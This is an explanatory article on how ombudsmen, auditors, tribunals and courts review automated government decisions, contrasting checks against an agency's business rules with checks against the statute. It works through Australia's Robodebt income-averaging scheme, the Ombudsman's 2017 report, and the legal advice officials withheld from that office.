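# Independent review of automated government decisions: when the reviewer relies on the agency's own rules

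## What reviewers of automated decisions check against

Government agencies use software to decide who gets a benefit, how much they get, and whether they must repay some of it. A decision about a person is automated when software makes it wholly or largely, using fixed rules or a statistical model. Much of this software is fairly simple. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about Australia's federal agencies. Its guide for those agencies, *Automated Decision Making* (2025), covers systems ranging from those that calculate a payment using a formula in legislation to those that use machine learning.

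A mistake in an automated decision system can affect thousands of cases, so people outside the agency check the system. These reviewers include ombudsmen, public auditors, tribunals, courts and consultants hired by the agency. They all need a review standard to measure decisions against, such as the statute, agency policy, the agency's own written rules, or fairness. Auditors call these standards "audit criteria". The choice of standard matters because the standards can conflict. For example, a decision can follow the agency's written rules exactly and still be unlawful.

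### From statute to decision

After Parliament passes a statute, lawyers and officials at the agency interpret it and usually write their interpretation down as policy. Analysts then turn the policy into business rules, the agency's written statement of what its software must do in each situation. Programmers turn the business rules into code, and the rules as they run in the software are called the encoded rules. The software applies the encoded rules to the facts it holds about a person to produce a decision.

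Problems can start with the statute, which may be unclear, or clear but harsh. Writing rules for a machine tends to expose this, because a programmer has to know what happens in every case, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman warns agencies that the exercise may reveal anomalies in the legislation. The agency may also misread a sound statute, or read it correctly but fail to update its policy when Parliament amends the law. Legislation prevails over policy, so a business rule that faithfully copies a mistaken policy is still unlawful.

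An analyst writing the business rules may leave out an exception or narrow the meaning of a word. Discretion, a legal power to choose an outcome after weighing the person's circumstances, is a particular problem. Drafters often signal it with "may" or with a test such as "fit and proper person". If an analyst replaces the weighing with a fixed cut-off, the agency no longer makes a choice that Parliament told it to make. Australian courts have not settled whether a human must exercise every discretion personally, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies not to automate discretions until they have independent external legal advice.

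Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, in ways that neither the public nor the courts can review. "Inevitably" seems too strong for a short payment formula, but Citron and Ryan Calo, in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), described American benefits systems into which programmers had put incorrect rules, more often through mistake or inattention than by design. Publishing the business rules does not fix this, because a reader still cannot tell whether the programmers implemented each rule correctly or what happens when several rules apply at once.

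Even correct code can give wrong answers when its data is wrong or incomplete. Two government databases may use "income" or "spouse" in different senses. An online form may ask too narrow a question to capture a fact that would have changed the outcome.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks agencies to make sure that legislation authorises each business rule, and to attach to each rule a citation of the section it comes from. The citations make the system traceable, meaning that a reviewer can follow each encoded rule back to the provision said to authorise it. The reviewer can then compare the two, though a citation doesn't prove that the rule is right.

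Some newer systems may have no written rules to trace. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions an American state agency that claimed its system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If nobody at an agency has written down the business rules, a reviewer has to check the software against the statute instead.

### Conformity and lawfulness

A conformity check tests whether the software does what the agency's business rules require. A lawfulness check tests whether the law requires or permits those rules and the decisions made under them. A reviewer who does only a conformity check assumes that the agency translated the law into business rules correctly.

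A statute and an agency's business rule can give opposite results. In an invented example, a statute grants an allowance to any parent who has a child for at least 35% of the nights in a year. The agency's business rule counts only school-term nights, and the code follows the rule exactly. Term covers 280 nights and the holidays cover the other 85. A father has his daughter for three nights in every fourteen during term, or 60 nights, and for the whole of the holidays. That makes 145 nights out of 365, nearly 40%, so the statute entitles him to the allowance. The software divides 60 by 280, gets 21%, and refuses him.

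Suppose the software refuses 1,000 parents in a year and 180 of them are in this father's position. One reviewer checks the refusals against the business rules, finds that all 1,000 comply, and reports no errors. Another checks them against the statute, counting each parent's nights over the whole year, and reports that 18% are wrong.

A bigger sample would not have helped the reviewer who worked from the rules, because every one of the 180 cases passes a conformity check however many files she opens. Nor would better code. In fact, if a programmer had counted the holidays by accident, the father would have got his money and the conformity check would have recorded an error. (Conformity checks are still worth doing. If the programmer had typed 53% where the rule had 35%, this is the check that would have caught it.)

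The lawfulness check has a gap here too, because it covers only refusals. Suppose a mother has her son for 101 nights in term and none in the holidays. That is 36% of term nights but only 28% of the year, so the agency pays her an allowance that the statute does not grant. Her file is not among the 1,000 because the agency did not refuse her.

The agency's form was presumably written to suit its rule, so it covers only term nights. An independent recalculation means working out the correct result from the law and the evidence without using the agency's rules or software. A reviewer who wants to do one has to ask the parents about holiday nights, because the agency's files don't record them.

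### Who reviews, and who can bind the agency

The ordinary division of work in Australia looks roughly like this, and other countries have similar arrangements.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer ordinarily decides | Does the result bind the agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant on an assurance review | Whatever the scope agreed with the agency covers | No |
| Ombudsman | Whether an agency's action was unlawful, unreasonable or otherwise wrong | No; the ombudsman recommends |
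| Public auditor | Whether an agency runs a program properly, measured against audit criteria | No; the auditor reports to parliament |
| Tribunal | What the correct decision is in one person's case | Yes, in that case |
| Court | Whether a decision was within the law | Yes, and the court's reading of the law governs later cases |

The agency itself commissions an assurance review, so the review's scope depends largely on how the agency words the request. If it asks a consultancy to confirm that a system implements the approved business rules, a careful consultant will do only a conformity check. Public auditors have more freedom because they choose their own criteria within international audit standards.

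Tribunals conduct what Australian lawyers call merits review, in which they make the decision again and can replace the agency's result with their own. Automation can complicate this because some statutes let an official replace a decision made by software. In its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel asks officials who instruct the drafters of federal bills to consider whether the replacement decision is itself open to merits review.

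Tribunals and courts can bind the agency, but only when somebody brings a case. If the father in the example wins at a tribunal, he gets his allowance, while the other 179 parents get nothing and the agency may well keep its rule. A court ruling on how to count nights would protect all the parents, if one of them could afford to seek it. An ombudsman handles complaints but can usually also open an investigation on the office's own initiative, called an own-motion investigation, which normally looks at a whole system.

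Such an investigation can go well beyond checking conformity. Under section 15 of Australia's Ombudsman Act 1976, in the February 2025 text on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), the Ombudsman can report against an agency if the Ombudsman is of the opinion that an action "appears to have been contrary to law", rested on a mistake of law or fact, or was unreasonable, unjust, oppressive or improperly discriminatory. Other grounds concern discretion, such as using a power for an improper purpose, ignoring a relevant consideration, or failing to give reasons when they were due. A catch-all ground covers action that was "otherwise, in all the circumstances, wrong".

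The Ombudsman can criticise even a lawful action if the rule of law, enactment or practice it followed "is or may be" unreasonable or unjust, and can recommend changing that rule, enactment or practice. New South Wales gave its own ombudsman much the same power in its original Act (NSW Legislation, 1974), under which unreasonable conduct counts as wrong "whether or not it is in accordance with any law".

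Section 15 does not limit the Ombudsman's inquiry to the business rules. In the invented example, the Ombudsman could therefore report that the 180 refusals appear contrary to law. If the agency then argued convincingly that its reading was correct, the Ombudsman could still call the school-term rule unreasonable.

The Ombudsman cannot make an agency act. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Complaints* page, the office cannot overturn or remake a decision, or direct an agency to pay compensation. If an agency does not respond adequately to a report, the Ombudsman can inform the Prime Minister and then send a report to both houses of Parliament. Agencies usually accept the office's recommendations before then, or at least they once did. A witness told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that agencies had accepted 49 of the 51 major recommendations in the Australian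 Ombudsman's public reports for 2005–06. The figure is old, and it may be high partly because the office recommended what agencies were willing to do.

### Why reviewers defer on the law

Ombudsmen and auditors often accept the agency's reading of the statute without question, partly because their own statutes limit what they can review. Australia's Ombudsman may investigate "a matter of administration" but not action taken by a minister, and a business rule sometimes implements a minister's choice. Britain's National Audit Act 1983 similarly does not entitle the national auditor to question the merits of policy objectives. Checking whether a rule complies with a statute is different from judging the merits of a policy, but agencies tend to call their legal readings "policy", and a cautious reviewer may then not question them.

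The role of the courts pushes the same way. In Australia only a court can settle what a statute means, so when the Ombudsman concludes that a rule is unlawful, that is an opinion, and an agency with contrary legal advice may stick to its own. The Act also steers individual complaints elsewhere. Once a complainant has gone to a court or tribunal, the Ombudsman must stop investigating unless there are special reasons to continue, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman generally declines complaints from people who could seek tribunal review. (Those restrictions concern complaints. They don't stop an own-motion investigation into the rule itself.)

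The Act gives the Ombudsman a way to get help with a legal question. Under section 10A, the Ombudsman can refer a question about an agency's use of a power to the Administrative Review Tribunal, the main federal tribunal for merits review, which may give an advisory opinion. Under section 11, the Ombudsman can instead recommend that the head of the agency refer the question, and the head then has 30 days to do so unless they agree on a longer period. Both sections were still in the Act in October 2026, according to the contents list on the Federal Register of Legislation's *Ombudsman Act 1976* (1976) page.

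Cost is probably also a strong reason why reviewers check conformity rather than lawfulness. A conformity check requires the business rules, access to the system and some test cases. A lawfulness check also requires lawyers, and often evidence the agency never collected, such as the holiday nights.

Reviewers also depend on the agency for documents. Services Australia, which administers federal welfare payments, tells its staff that the Ombudsman's powers are similar to a royal commission's. Under section 9, the Ombudsman can compel an agency to hand over even confidential legal advice, though some material is exempt, such as Cabinet deliberations that the Attorney-General certifies as off limits. In practice, however, the office often requests documents without using these powers, and the agency's staff then search for them. The tax ombudsman told the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs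 Legislation Committee, which was examining a 2024 bill on ombudsmen's powers, that a reviewer cannot ask for a document without knowing that it exists. According to the committee's report, two departments withheld key documents from the Ombudsman's inquiries into Robodebt, an automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments. The national auditor was better placed because auditors could access agencies' computer systems directly. Parliament has since given the Ombudsman the same ability.

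Deference can also be the right choice. An agency's lawyers often know a statute, its amendments and its case law better than a generalist reviewer does. The invented example supplied the correct legal answer, which real reviewers have to work out for themselves. If an ombudsman persuades an agency to adopt a mistaken reading, the agency may pay out money that Parliament never authorised. An auditor who seems to second-guess government policy risks losing the reputation for neutrality on which audit reports depend. Conformity checks are also easier to reproduce, because two competent auditors with the same rules and files should get the same answer, whereas they may disagree about a disputed section of a statute.

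These arguments are strongest where the statute can reasonably be read in two ways and a tribunal or court is likely to choose between them soon. They are much weaker where nobody is going to bring the case. A parent whose letter puts his share of nights at 21% may assume that he has miscounted, or that the agency knows the law, and so the tribunal the ombudsman is deferring to never hears about the rule. The arguments also don't excuse a reviewer who reports "no errors" without naming the standard. A reviewer who would rather not rule on the law can at least ask the agency which section of the statute authorises each business rule, and tell readers if nobody outside the agency has tested the answer.

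## Robodebt: the 2017 Ombudsman report on income averaging

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare, and demanded the money back. The automated version, officially the Online Compliance Intervention, was widely known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, since renamed Services Australia, ran it through its welfare arm, Centrelink.

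In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office opened an own-motion investigation. Three months later the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, published *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn 2017), in which he said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate, based on the information the department held. The Commonwealth later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated by averaging people's income.

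### From tax record to debt notice

Employers tell the Australian Taxation Office how much they paid each worker over a year and between which dates. The department had matched those figures against recipients' declared earnings since 2004, but staff could investigate only about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 discrepancies found each year. A compliance officer would ask the person for payslips and, if the person didn't provide them, use legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Staff guidelines allowed averaging only if "every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted".

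Robodebt removed most of that work. Staff applied the new method by hand to 100,000 cases from July 2015, and software took over in 2016, with a trial of 1,000 cases in July and the full rollout in September. The department expected about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. As Glenn described it, each one went roughly like this:

1. The department compared the pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the earnings the person had declared to Centrelink.
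2. If the gap was large enough, the software sent a letter, often about work from several years earlier. The person had 21 days to go online and confirm or correct the figures.
3. If the person entered their pay for each fortnight, the software used those amounts. If they didn't answer, or accepted the tax-office figure, it spread the total evenly over the period of employment that the employer had reported. If they accounted for only some fortnights, it spread the balance over the rest.
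4. The software recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and sent a notice for any overpayment. It also added a 10% recovery fee unless the person had said that personal factors affected their reporting. Debt collectors pursued people who didn't pay.

The department had stopped asking employers for payroll records, so it was now up to the recipient to find them.

### What averaging does to the income test

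Under the income test for Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment payment, a person's benefit for a fortnight depended on their earnings in that fortnight. For a single person in 2014–15, the full rate was roughly $520. The first $100 of earnings did not reduce the benefit, each dollar from $100 to $250 cut it by 50 cents, and each dollar above $250 cut it by 60 cents.

For example, a woman might earn $26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, at $2,000 a fortnight, and then lose her job. If she claims Newstart for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings, she receives $520 a fortnight, or $6,760 in all, and owes nothing.

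But her employer told the tax office that she was employed for the whole year. A few years later she moves house and never sees the department's letter. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and assigns her earnings of $1,000 to every fortnight. The income test reduces her benefit by $75 for the earnings between $100 and $250, and by $450 for the $750 above that. The total, $525, is more than her benefit, so the software treats her as entitled to nothing and raises a debt of $6,760. The recovery fee brings the debt to $7,436.

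This false debt arises because the employer reported the wrong dates. With the right dates, the software would have spread her earnings over the 13 fortnights she worked and would not have changed her benefit. Glenn knew that reported dates could be misleading, and gave the example of a student who works for two weeks in each holiday break but whose employer reports one continuous job. Correct dates also don't help a casual worker whose shifts vary within the same job.

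Averaging sometimes favours the recipient. Suppose someone on benefit underreports their income, having earned nothing in one fortnight and $400 in the next. Under the income test, their benefit should fall by $165 over the two fortnights, but if the software assigns $200 to each, it falls by only $100. The results are worst for recipients who earn too much in some fortnights to get any benefit and nothing in others. Averaging then moves income from fortnights when their benefit was already zero to fortnights when it wipes out a benefit they were entitled to.

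Uneven income was normal among the people the scheme targeted. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reported that more than 90% had periods when their fortnightly income differed from their average by over $100, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by over $200. About 500,000 people went onto Newstart during 2015–16 and 325,000 left it, so it was also common to claim for only part of a year.

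### What the Ombudsman checked

Complaints about Robodebt debts prompted the investigation. The Ombudsman's office received 331 of them between November 2016 and March 2017, according to its written answers to the Parliament of Australia. Investigators met the department's staff on site, read internal documents, and talked to legal advocacy services and other oversight bodies.

Glenn wrote that the report "does not comment on the policy rationale behind the OCI process", referring to the scheme by the initials of its official name, Online Compliance Intervention. That limit was reasonable, since the government decides whether to pursue old overpayments. But whether an average can establish a debt is a legal question, and the limit did not exclude it. Glenn's list of what the investigation had focused on began with the accuracy of debts, "in particular" averaged ones.

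To judge accuracy, the investigators examined the business rules. Glenn concluded that these are "comprehensive and accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements". The passage is about how the software handled leave payments, termination payments, allowances and various concessions, so the conclusion is narrower than the finding of lawfulness it resembles when quoted alone. Those rules may well have been right, but they governed what the software did with a fortnight's income once it had a figure. Averaging was how the software made up that figure when the person hadn't supplied one.

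Glenn stated the law on averaging correctly a few paragraphs later. He explained that entitlement in a fortnight depends on income in that fortnight, and that tax data usually gives an annual total without the detail needed to assess entitlement. He also quoted the department's own guideline, under which averaging could give incorrect results and "Evidence is required to support the claim that a legally recoverable debt exists."

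The published report does not address whether a debt based only on averaged income was legally recoverable, although a draft had included text on legality. Glenn discussed the risk of over-recovery, which he thought the department should research more thoroughly, and listed the situations in which the software averaged income.

In the executive summary, Glenn said he was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS at the time" of the decision. The qualification about available information is crucial. In the worked example, that information is a figure of $26,000 and a pair of dates. The business rules turn those into a debt of $6,760, so the debt is accurate in Glenn's sense even though the woman owes nothing. Any system that passes a conformity check could be called accurate in the same sense.

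Glenn handled the 10% fee differently from averaging. The Social Security Act exempts people who had a reasonable excuse for not providing information, and charging the fee automatically might have improperly restricted the discretion to apply that exemption. Glenn said that only the courts could answer whether the department's safeguards were enough. The office thus raised a legal doubt without settling it, and it could have done the same for averaging.

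### The case studies and the 20% figure

Glenn's case studies show what happened when the department looked at people's actual earnings. These are six of them.

| Complainant | First debt | Debt after reassessment | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms H | $5,874.53 | $0 | Left a job in November; the tax data had her there all year |
| Ms C | $4,386.09 | $507.55 | Fluctuating casual pay from several employers |
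| Mr S | $3,777.43 | $0 | Casual security guard who said he claimed only when not working |
| Ms G | $2,914.20 | $610.07 | Did not respond in time; later supplied payslips |
| Ms D | $2,203.24 | $332.21 | Varying casual work for three employers |
| Ms B | $1,441.64 | $267.51 | On benefit for six weeks before starting full-time work |

The six debts fell from $20,597.13 to $1,717.34, a cut of 92%. That percentage can't be applied to the whole scheme, because people who complain to an ombudsman are not a random sample, but the cases show how the false debts arose. Mr S accepted the tax-office figure online because it was correct for the year. Ms D had payslips and a diary of her hours but couldn't work out how to enter fortnightly earnings. She said she asked for a reassessment and got a text message affirming the debt at two o'clock the next morning.

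Ms H's debt was inaccurate even on the information the department held. Centrelink contacted her employer in December 2010 and confirmed that she had stopped working there on 26 November. That information was still on her record in 2016, when the software averaged her income across the whole year. Glenn reported this and recommended that staff check the department's own files, but he did not change the general statement about accuracy.

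Glenn also disputed the 20% "error" rate that critics were quoting. About 20% of the people who received a letter turned out to have no debt after they explained the discrepancy. He thought it reasonable to ask people for an explanation, and pointed out that the old manual process had found no debt in a similar share of cases, between 17.23% and 25.5% from 2007 to 2010.

He was right that a query is not an error, but the 20% figure does not show whether the debts the department did raise were correct. Ms D owed $332.21, so she was not among the people with no debt, yet the department first demanded more than six times that amount. The old process was also a poor comparison, because officers had normally tried to get payslips or payroll records before they raised a debt. In the department's 2015 pilot, only 40% of people made contact after the first letter, and half of those chose to go ahead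 with the tax-office figures. If the department used the same figures for everyone who did not respond, about four in five cases relied on them.

Glenn noted in a footnote that the department had started with the higher-risk discrepancies, so later cases might include more that would not turn out to be debts. This makes the comparison look even weaker, because the share of people with no debt should then have gone up. If it stayed at 20%, one possible reason is that many people with a good explanation never managed to give it.

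The investigators asked whether the department had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and the department said it had not. Glenn concluded that it therefore could not know how common or how large the errors were in either direction. He also found that the debts were accurate based on the available information. Without that qualification, the two findings would contradict each other.

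### What the report criticised

Glenn was much more critical of how the department treated people. Its early letters left out the compliance helpline number and didn't explain that using the tax-office figure could increase a debt. He thought it was not reasonable or fair to make people find evidence from several years ago, when the tax office requires people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. He also said that better planning and testing could have reduced many of the problems.

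The Ombudsman's eight recommendations covered the recovery fee, clearer letters and screens, and more help for vulnerable people. In one, he asked the department to use its legal powers to obtain pay records when a person had genuinely tried and failed to get them. This would have prevented some false debts. He also wanted a comprehensive evaluation before the scheme expanded. By the time he published the report, the department had already extended the deadline to 28 days from receipt of the letter, started using registered post, made it easier to use bank statements and sent more complex cases to staff.

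Probably the most useful idea in the report didn't become a numbered recommendation. Glenn suggested that the department test "a sizeable sample" of debts, including those of people who had never responded. If staff had obtained payroll records for that sample and applied the statute to them, they would have recalculated the debts independently. In the numbered recommendation, Glenn asked only for an evaluation and "further consideration" of how to reduce over-recovery.

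In his recommendations on letters and screens, Glenn assumed that the department would keep using averaging. He wanted it to warn people that averaged debts "may be less accurate", especially if their income fluctuated. The warning would have helped some people to respond in time, but not those who couldn't find their records, and an average would still not have been evidence of what a person actually earned.

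### What a lawfulness check would have found

Under section 1223 of the Social Security Act 1991, a person owes a debt if they obtained a benefit they were not entitled to. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so the department needed evidence about particular fortnights. An annual total provides that only if there is also reason to think the pay was steady. Glenn described both the Act and the averaging rule, and a reviewer could have worked this out from them by asking the department which section allowed it to assume an even income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that the department's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the Act.

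Terry Carney had reached a similar view of the law before Glenn published. He was a law professor and a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then conducted merits review of federal decisions. On 8 March 2017 he gave the first of five decisions explaining why Robodebt was unlawful, according to a minister's speech in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The minister said the government of the day could have appealed or changed its policy, but did neither. An appeal might have led to a court ruling that applied to everyone.

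Officials could also easily miss what the tribunal had said. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). Carney did not get another term on the tribunal, and he took the argument to the public. In *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), he wrote that the scheme essentially made recipients prove they had not been overpaid, and that the debts had no legal foundation.

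Glenn has a partial defence. No court had ruled on averaging by April 2017, the department withheld documents from his office, and Australia's anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), found that a senior official intentionally misled the office. But he could see the gap between a fortnightly test and an annual average without a ruling or the withheld documents, because he had described it himself. He could have used his powers to report that the debts appeared unlawful or unreasonable, or tried to get the question before the tribunal. The Royal Commission found that he had taken none of the steps open to him to settle whether the scheme was legal (quoted in The Canberra Times, *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*).

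### How ministers and officials used the report

The former coalition government used the report to defend keeping the scheme, as Canberra Daily's *Former watchdog head fronts robodebt royal commission* recounts. A minister could truthfully tell a journalist that the Ombudsman had examined the business rules, was satisfied with the accuracy of the debts and had rejected the 20% error rate. The minister could easily leave out the qualification about available information, which probably meant little to anyone who didn't know how averaging worked.

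Jason McNamara, a senior public servant in the department, readily admitted to the Royal Commission that he had tried to influence the Ombudsman when the office asked for comments on the report. Asked whether he had seen a chance to get findings that fitted the department's narrative, he replied that it was "useful if the Ombudsman has the correct reflection", according to Pearls and Irritations' *A watchdog without bark or bite*. Asking for comments was not wrong in itself, since agencies normally get to correct mistakes in reports about them. But the agency knows far more about the system than the reviewer does, and can present its preferred account as a correction.

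The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good". It found that the report's silence and lack of clarity had given Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy" and its supporters a "shield against criticism". Nobody can know whether a finding of apparent illegality would have stopped the scheme in 2017, since the government was already ignoring its tribunal's decisions. But the scheme had not yet reached most of the people it would target. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts 681,292 reviews from early 2017 onwards.

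The office reviewed the scheme again under a new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, and in April 2019 announced "significant progress" on its eight recommendations from 2017 (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). This time it judged the department largely against the office's own earlier advice. None of the recommendations had told the department to stop averaging, so it could make good progress on all eight while still raising unlawful debts. Groves (2025) notes that the Royal Commission later criticised both inquiries heavily, and describes the office as one of several parts of the accountability system that failed to reveal the scheme's illegality.

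### The court cases and the bill

Two test cases in the Federal Court were needed to establish that the debts were invalid, according to the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023). BTW Media reports that in the second case, in 2019, the Commonwealth accepted that it could not lawfully establish Deanna Amato's debt solely by averaging tax data, and consented to the court's orders. That November the government announced it would no longer raise debts on averaging alone.

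A class action on behalf of the other recipients, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, began the same month. The Commonwealth again admitted that it had no proper legal basis for averaged debts, and agreed to let the court declare them invalid as part of a settlement. Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, made the declaration in June 2021. It covers decisions that meet four conditions:

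- The person's benefit depended on fortnightly income.
- The Commonwealth assumed that the person had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported.
- It relied solely on tax-office data, with no evidence that the pay was steady and nothing else to support the assumption.
- It got the assumed figure by averaging that data over a longer period.

The woman in the worked example meets all four conditions. Someone whose employer had confirmed a constant wage would not, so the declaration doesn't forbid all averaging. The Commonwealth conceded the point in both cases, so it never defended averaging through to judgment. That weakens the argument that Glenn was right to leave a difficult question to the courts.

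Murphy called the affair "a shameful chapter" in the administration of social security. He put the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, against about 433,000 people. The Commonwealth had recovered approximately $751 million from about 381,000 of them. (The University of Sydney gives 794,000 debts and about 526,000 people for a similar sum, so the count depends on the source.)

In May 2020 the government promised to refund repayments on debts based wholly or partly on income averaging. The Ombudsman reported in 2021 that Services Australia's system had no reliable indicator of which debts relied on averaged income (Sadler, *ServicesAus' tech systems made robodebt worse*). Staff had to work through the debts largely by hand, and for some months the agency kept recovering money that it knew it probably had no right to. In 2017 Glenn had been satisfied that the system was "auditable",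 but he evidently hadn't tested whether the department could identify the debts produced by a particular rule.

The 2021 settlement added about $112 million in compensation. Murphy approved it partly on the basis that there was little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, and two class action members used them to reopen the case, alleging that officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. In June 2026 Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved a new agreement. He thought the illegality had "certainly" become clear by 2017, and mentioned how Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for the department, had used the Ombudsman's report.

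Under the new agreement, the Commonwealth will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million. Up to $475 million of the new money is for compensation, from which the court allowed $35 million for the litigation's funder. The rest covers legal and administrative costs. About 116,000 people had registered by the time of the judgment. Those who repaid more than they owed can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss, and people who repaid nothing can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone who suffered more can ask for an individual assessment instead. So can people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Beach expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028.

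## Robodebt: the legal advice given to the Ombudsman

Before their 2017 investigation formally began, the Ombudsman's staff were asking which law allowed averaging. A draft of the report raised doubts about legality, but the published version left them out. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reproduces many of the emails from those months, so readers can follow the question almost day by day.

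The investigators dealt with two departments. Human Services ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the legislation behind it.

### The advice of 2014

In late 2014, while Human Services was still designing the scheme, Social Services asked its lawyers whether the government could average annual tax data to work out fortnightly entitlements. Accounts differ slightly on how firmly the lawyers answered. The Royal Commission wrote in one place that they had advised that averaging "may not be consistent with social security legislation". Social Services later told the Ombudsman they had advised that the legislation would not support it.

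Human Services knew about the objection. Its brief of 12 February 2015 to Scott Morrison, then the Social Services minister, mentioned advice from Social Services that "legislative change would also be needed". Six weeks later a cabinet committee approved the scheme after reading a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. Between the brief and the approval, Human Services assured Social Services that it would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers while the departments were preparing the proposal.

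Social Services therefore had some reason to think that the problem had gone away. The New Daily (2023) reported that Paul McBride, a former official there, agreed at the Royal Commission that Human Services had misled his department, after the Commissioner suggested it had been "double-crossed". But the Royal Commission didn't accept that he and his colleagues had been unaware until 2017 that averaging was in use. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Commission found that McBride and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, had attended a presentation in March 2016 whose slides showed it.

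### The advice of January 2017

On 6 January 2017, Human Services staff showed the Ombudsman's investigators the online system. They said averaging was not new and that they had always used it when neither the employer nor the recipient could supply fortnightly figures. Louise Macleod, the acting senior assistant Ombudsman, recorded an action item for the department to send "the legislation provision which it says allows averaging".

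Over the following weekend, Social Services officials prepared for their own first meeting with the investigators. On Sunday 15 January Emma Kate McGuirk, a manager in the department, emailed the 2014 advice to Wilson and to Catherine Halbert, whose group had taken over compliance policy a few weeks earlier. That afternoon Human Services told them by phone that it used averaging only as a "last resort". The three women met the investigators the next morning, and none mentioned the 2014 advice.

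Later that day McGuirk rang Anne Pulford, a departmental lawyer who had helped write it. Pulford recalled McGuirk conveying that the department needed a legal way to justify using averaged income when it had nothing better. At 3:46 pm Pulford emailed her supervisor that "we can make an argument to support the position discussed". Two days later McGuirk put the question in writing, asking whether the department could lawfully use averaging as a last resort "to determine the debt" if it had income information but the recipient had not said when they earned the money.

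Pulford replied on 24 January. She was advising on a general basis, she wrote, without details of the information source or the period, and with that proviso "the answer is yes". Her reason was that the head of the department had to consider the available information and whether it cast enough doubt on a past payment "to justify taking action". The advice cited no legislation or case law, according to Lawyers Weekly. Five days before it arrived, Halbert had already cleared a briefing note in which senior staff were "comfortable that the current process is lawful and clear". (McGuirk said that Pulford had by then told her informally where the advice was heading.)

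McGuirk had asked about determining a debt, but Pulford's answer was about justifying action. Terry Carney distinguished between the two in his tribunal decision of 8 March 2017, finding that averaged tax data was "too slight a basis" for a debt and could at best justify using the department's powers of inquiry.

The Royal Commission concluded that the 2017 advice was wrong, that Pulford most likely knew it, and that McGuirk had put pressure on her. Pulford told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that she had only a "vague memory" of needing to find a legal basis and could not remember whether anyone had mentioned Robodebt. The emails make it hard to believe that Social Services was asking with an open mind, since Pulford had settled on the answer within hours of the phone call.

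### What the departments supplied

The investigators asked for legal advice three times, and each time the department concerned held something back.

| Request | What the investigators received | What the department held back |
|---|---|---|
| To Human Services, January: advice relating to the scheme | Several advices, mostly from 2015, on decision processes and data matching | Two papers on averaging that its own lawyers had written that month |
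| To Social Services, 19 February: any advice on averaging, past or present | The 2017 advice | The 2014 advice |
| To Social Services, 24 February: the advice about changing the law, and related notes, documents and emails | Both advices combined in one document, with an explanation | The instructions on which the lawyers had based the 2014 advice |

Human Services could offer little defence of averaging. The department had no legal advice on the practice when its acting secretary asked for some on 6 January. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the permanent secretary, told officers to stop work on the request because she feared the Ombudsman would learn the scheme was unlawful. Catherine Holmes, the Royal Commissioner, called the department's internal legal advice "about as lame as you can get", according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

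Annette Musolino, the chief counsel, listed seven possible legal issues on 23 January. The fourth was "Is it lawful to 'average' absent any other income information?" She recommended that outside government lawyers review the whole process. Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of the scheme, apparently decided against it. Musolino told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that she didn't yet know whether there was a problem, and would not have been brave enough to confront Golightly directly.

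The next day Human Services sent the investigators its advice on process. The investigators noticed that this advice assumed a human decision-maker and did not deal with full automation. But after a meeting on 3 February, a Human Services manager recorded the outstanding request as being for "any legal advices that the department thinks would be useful". That wording let the department choose what to provide, and its lawyers decided that the documents already sent were enough.

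Macleod's request to Social Services on 19 February left the department less choice about what to provide. She asked for copies of any legal advice about averaging income to calculate overpayments, "either in the past or in the context of the OCI". Pulford found the 2014 advice and told Robert Hurman, the official handling the reply, that the request seemed to cover it. Hurman disagreed, because Macleod had also written that she wanted to understand averaging as a last resort. Pulford's manager answered that the reason for the request could not limit what its words plainly covered.

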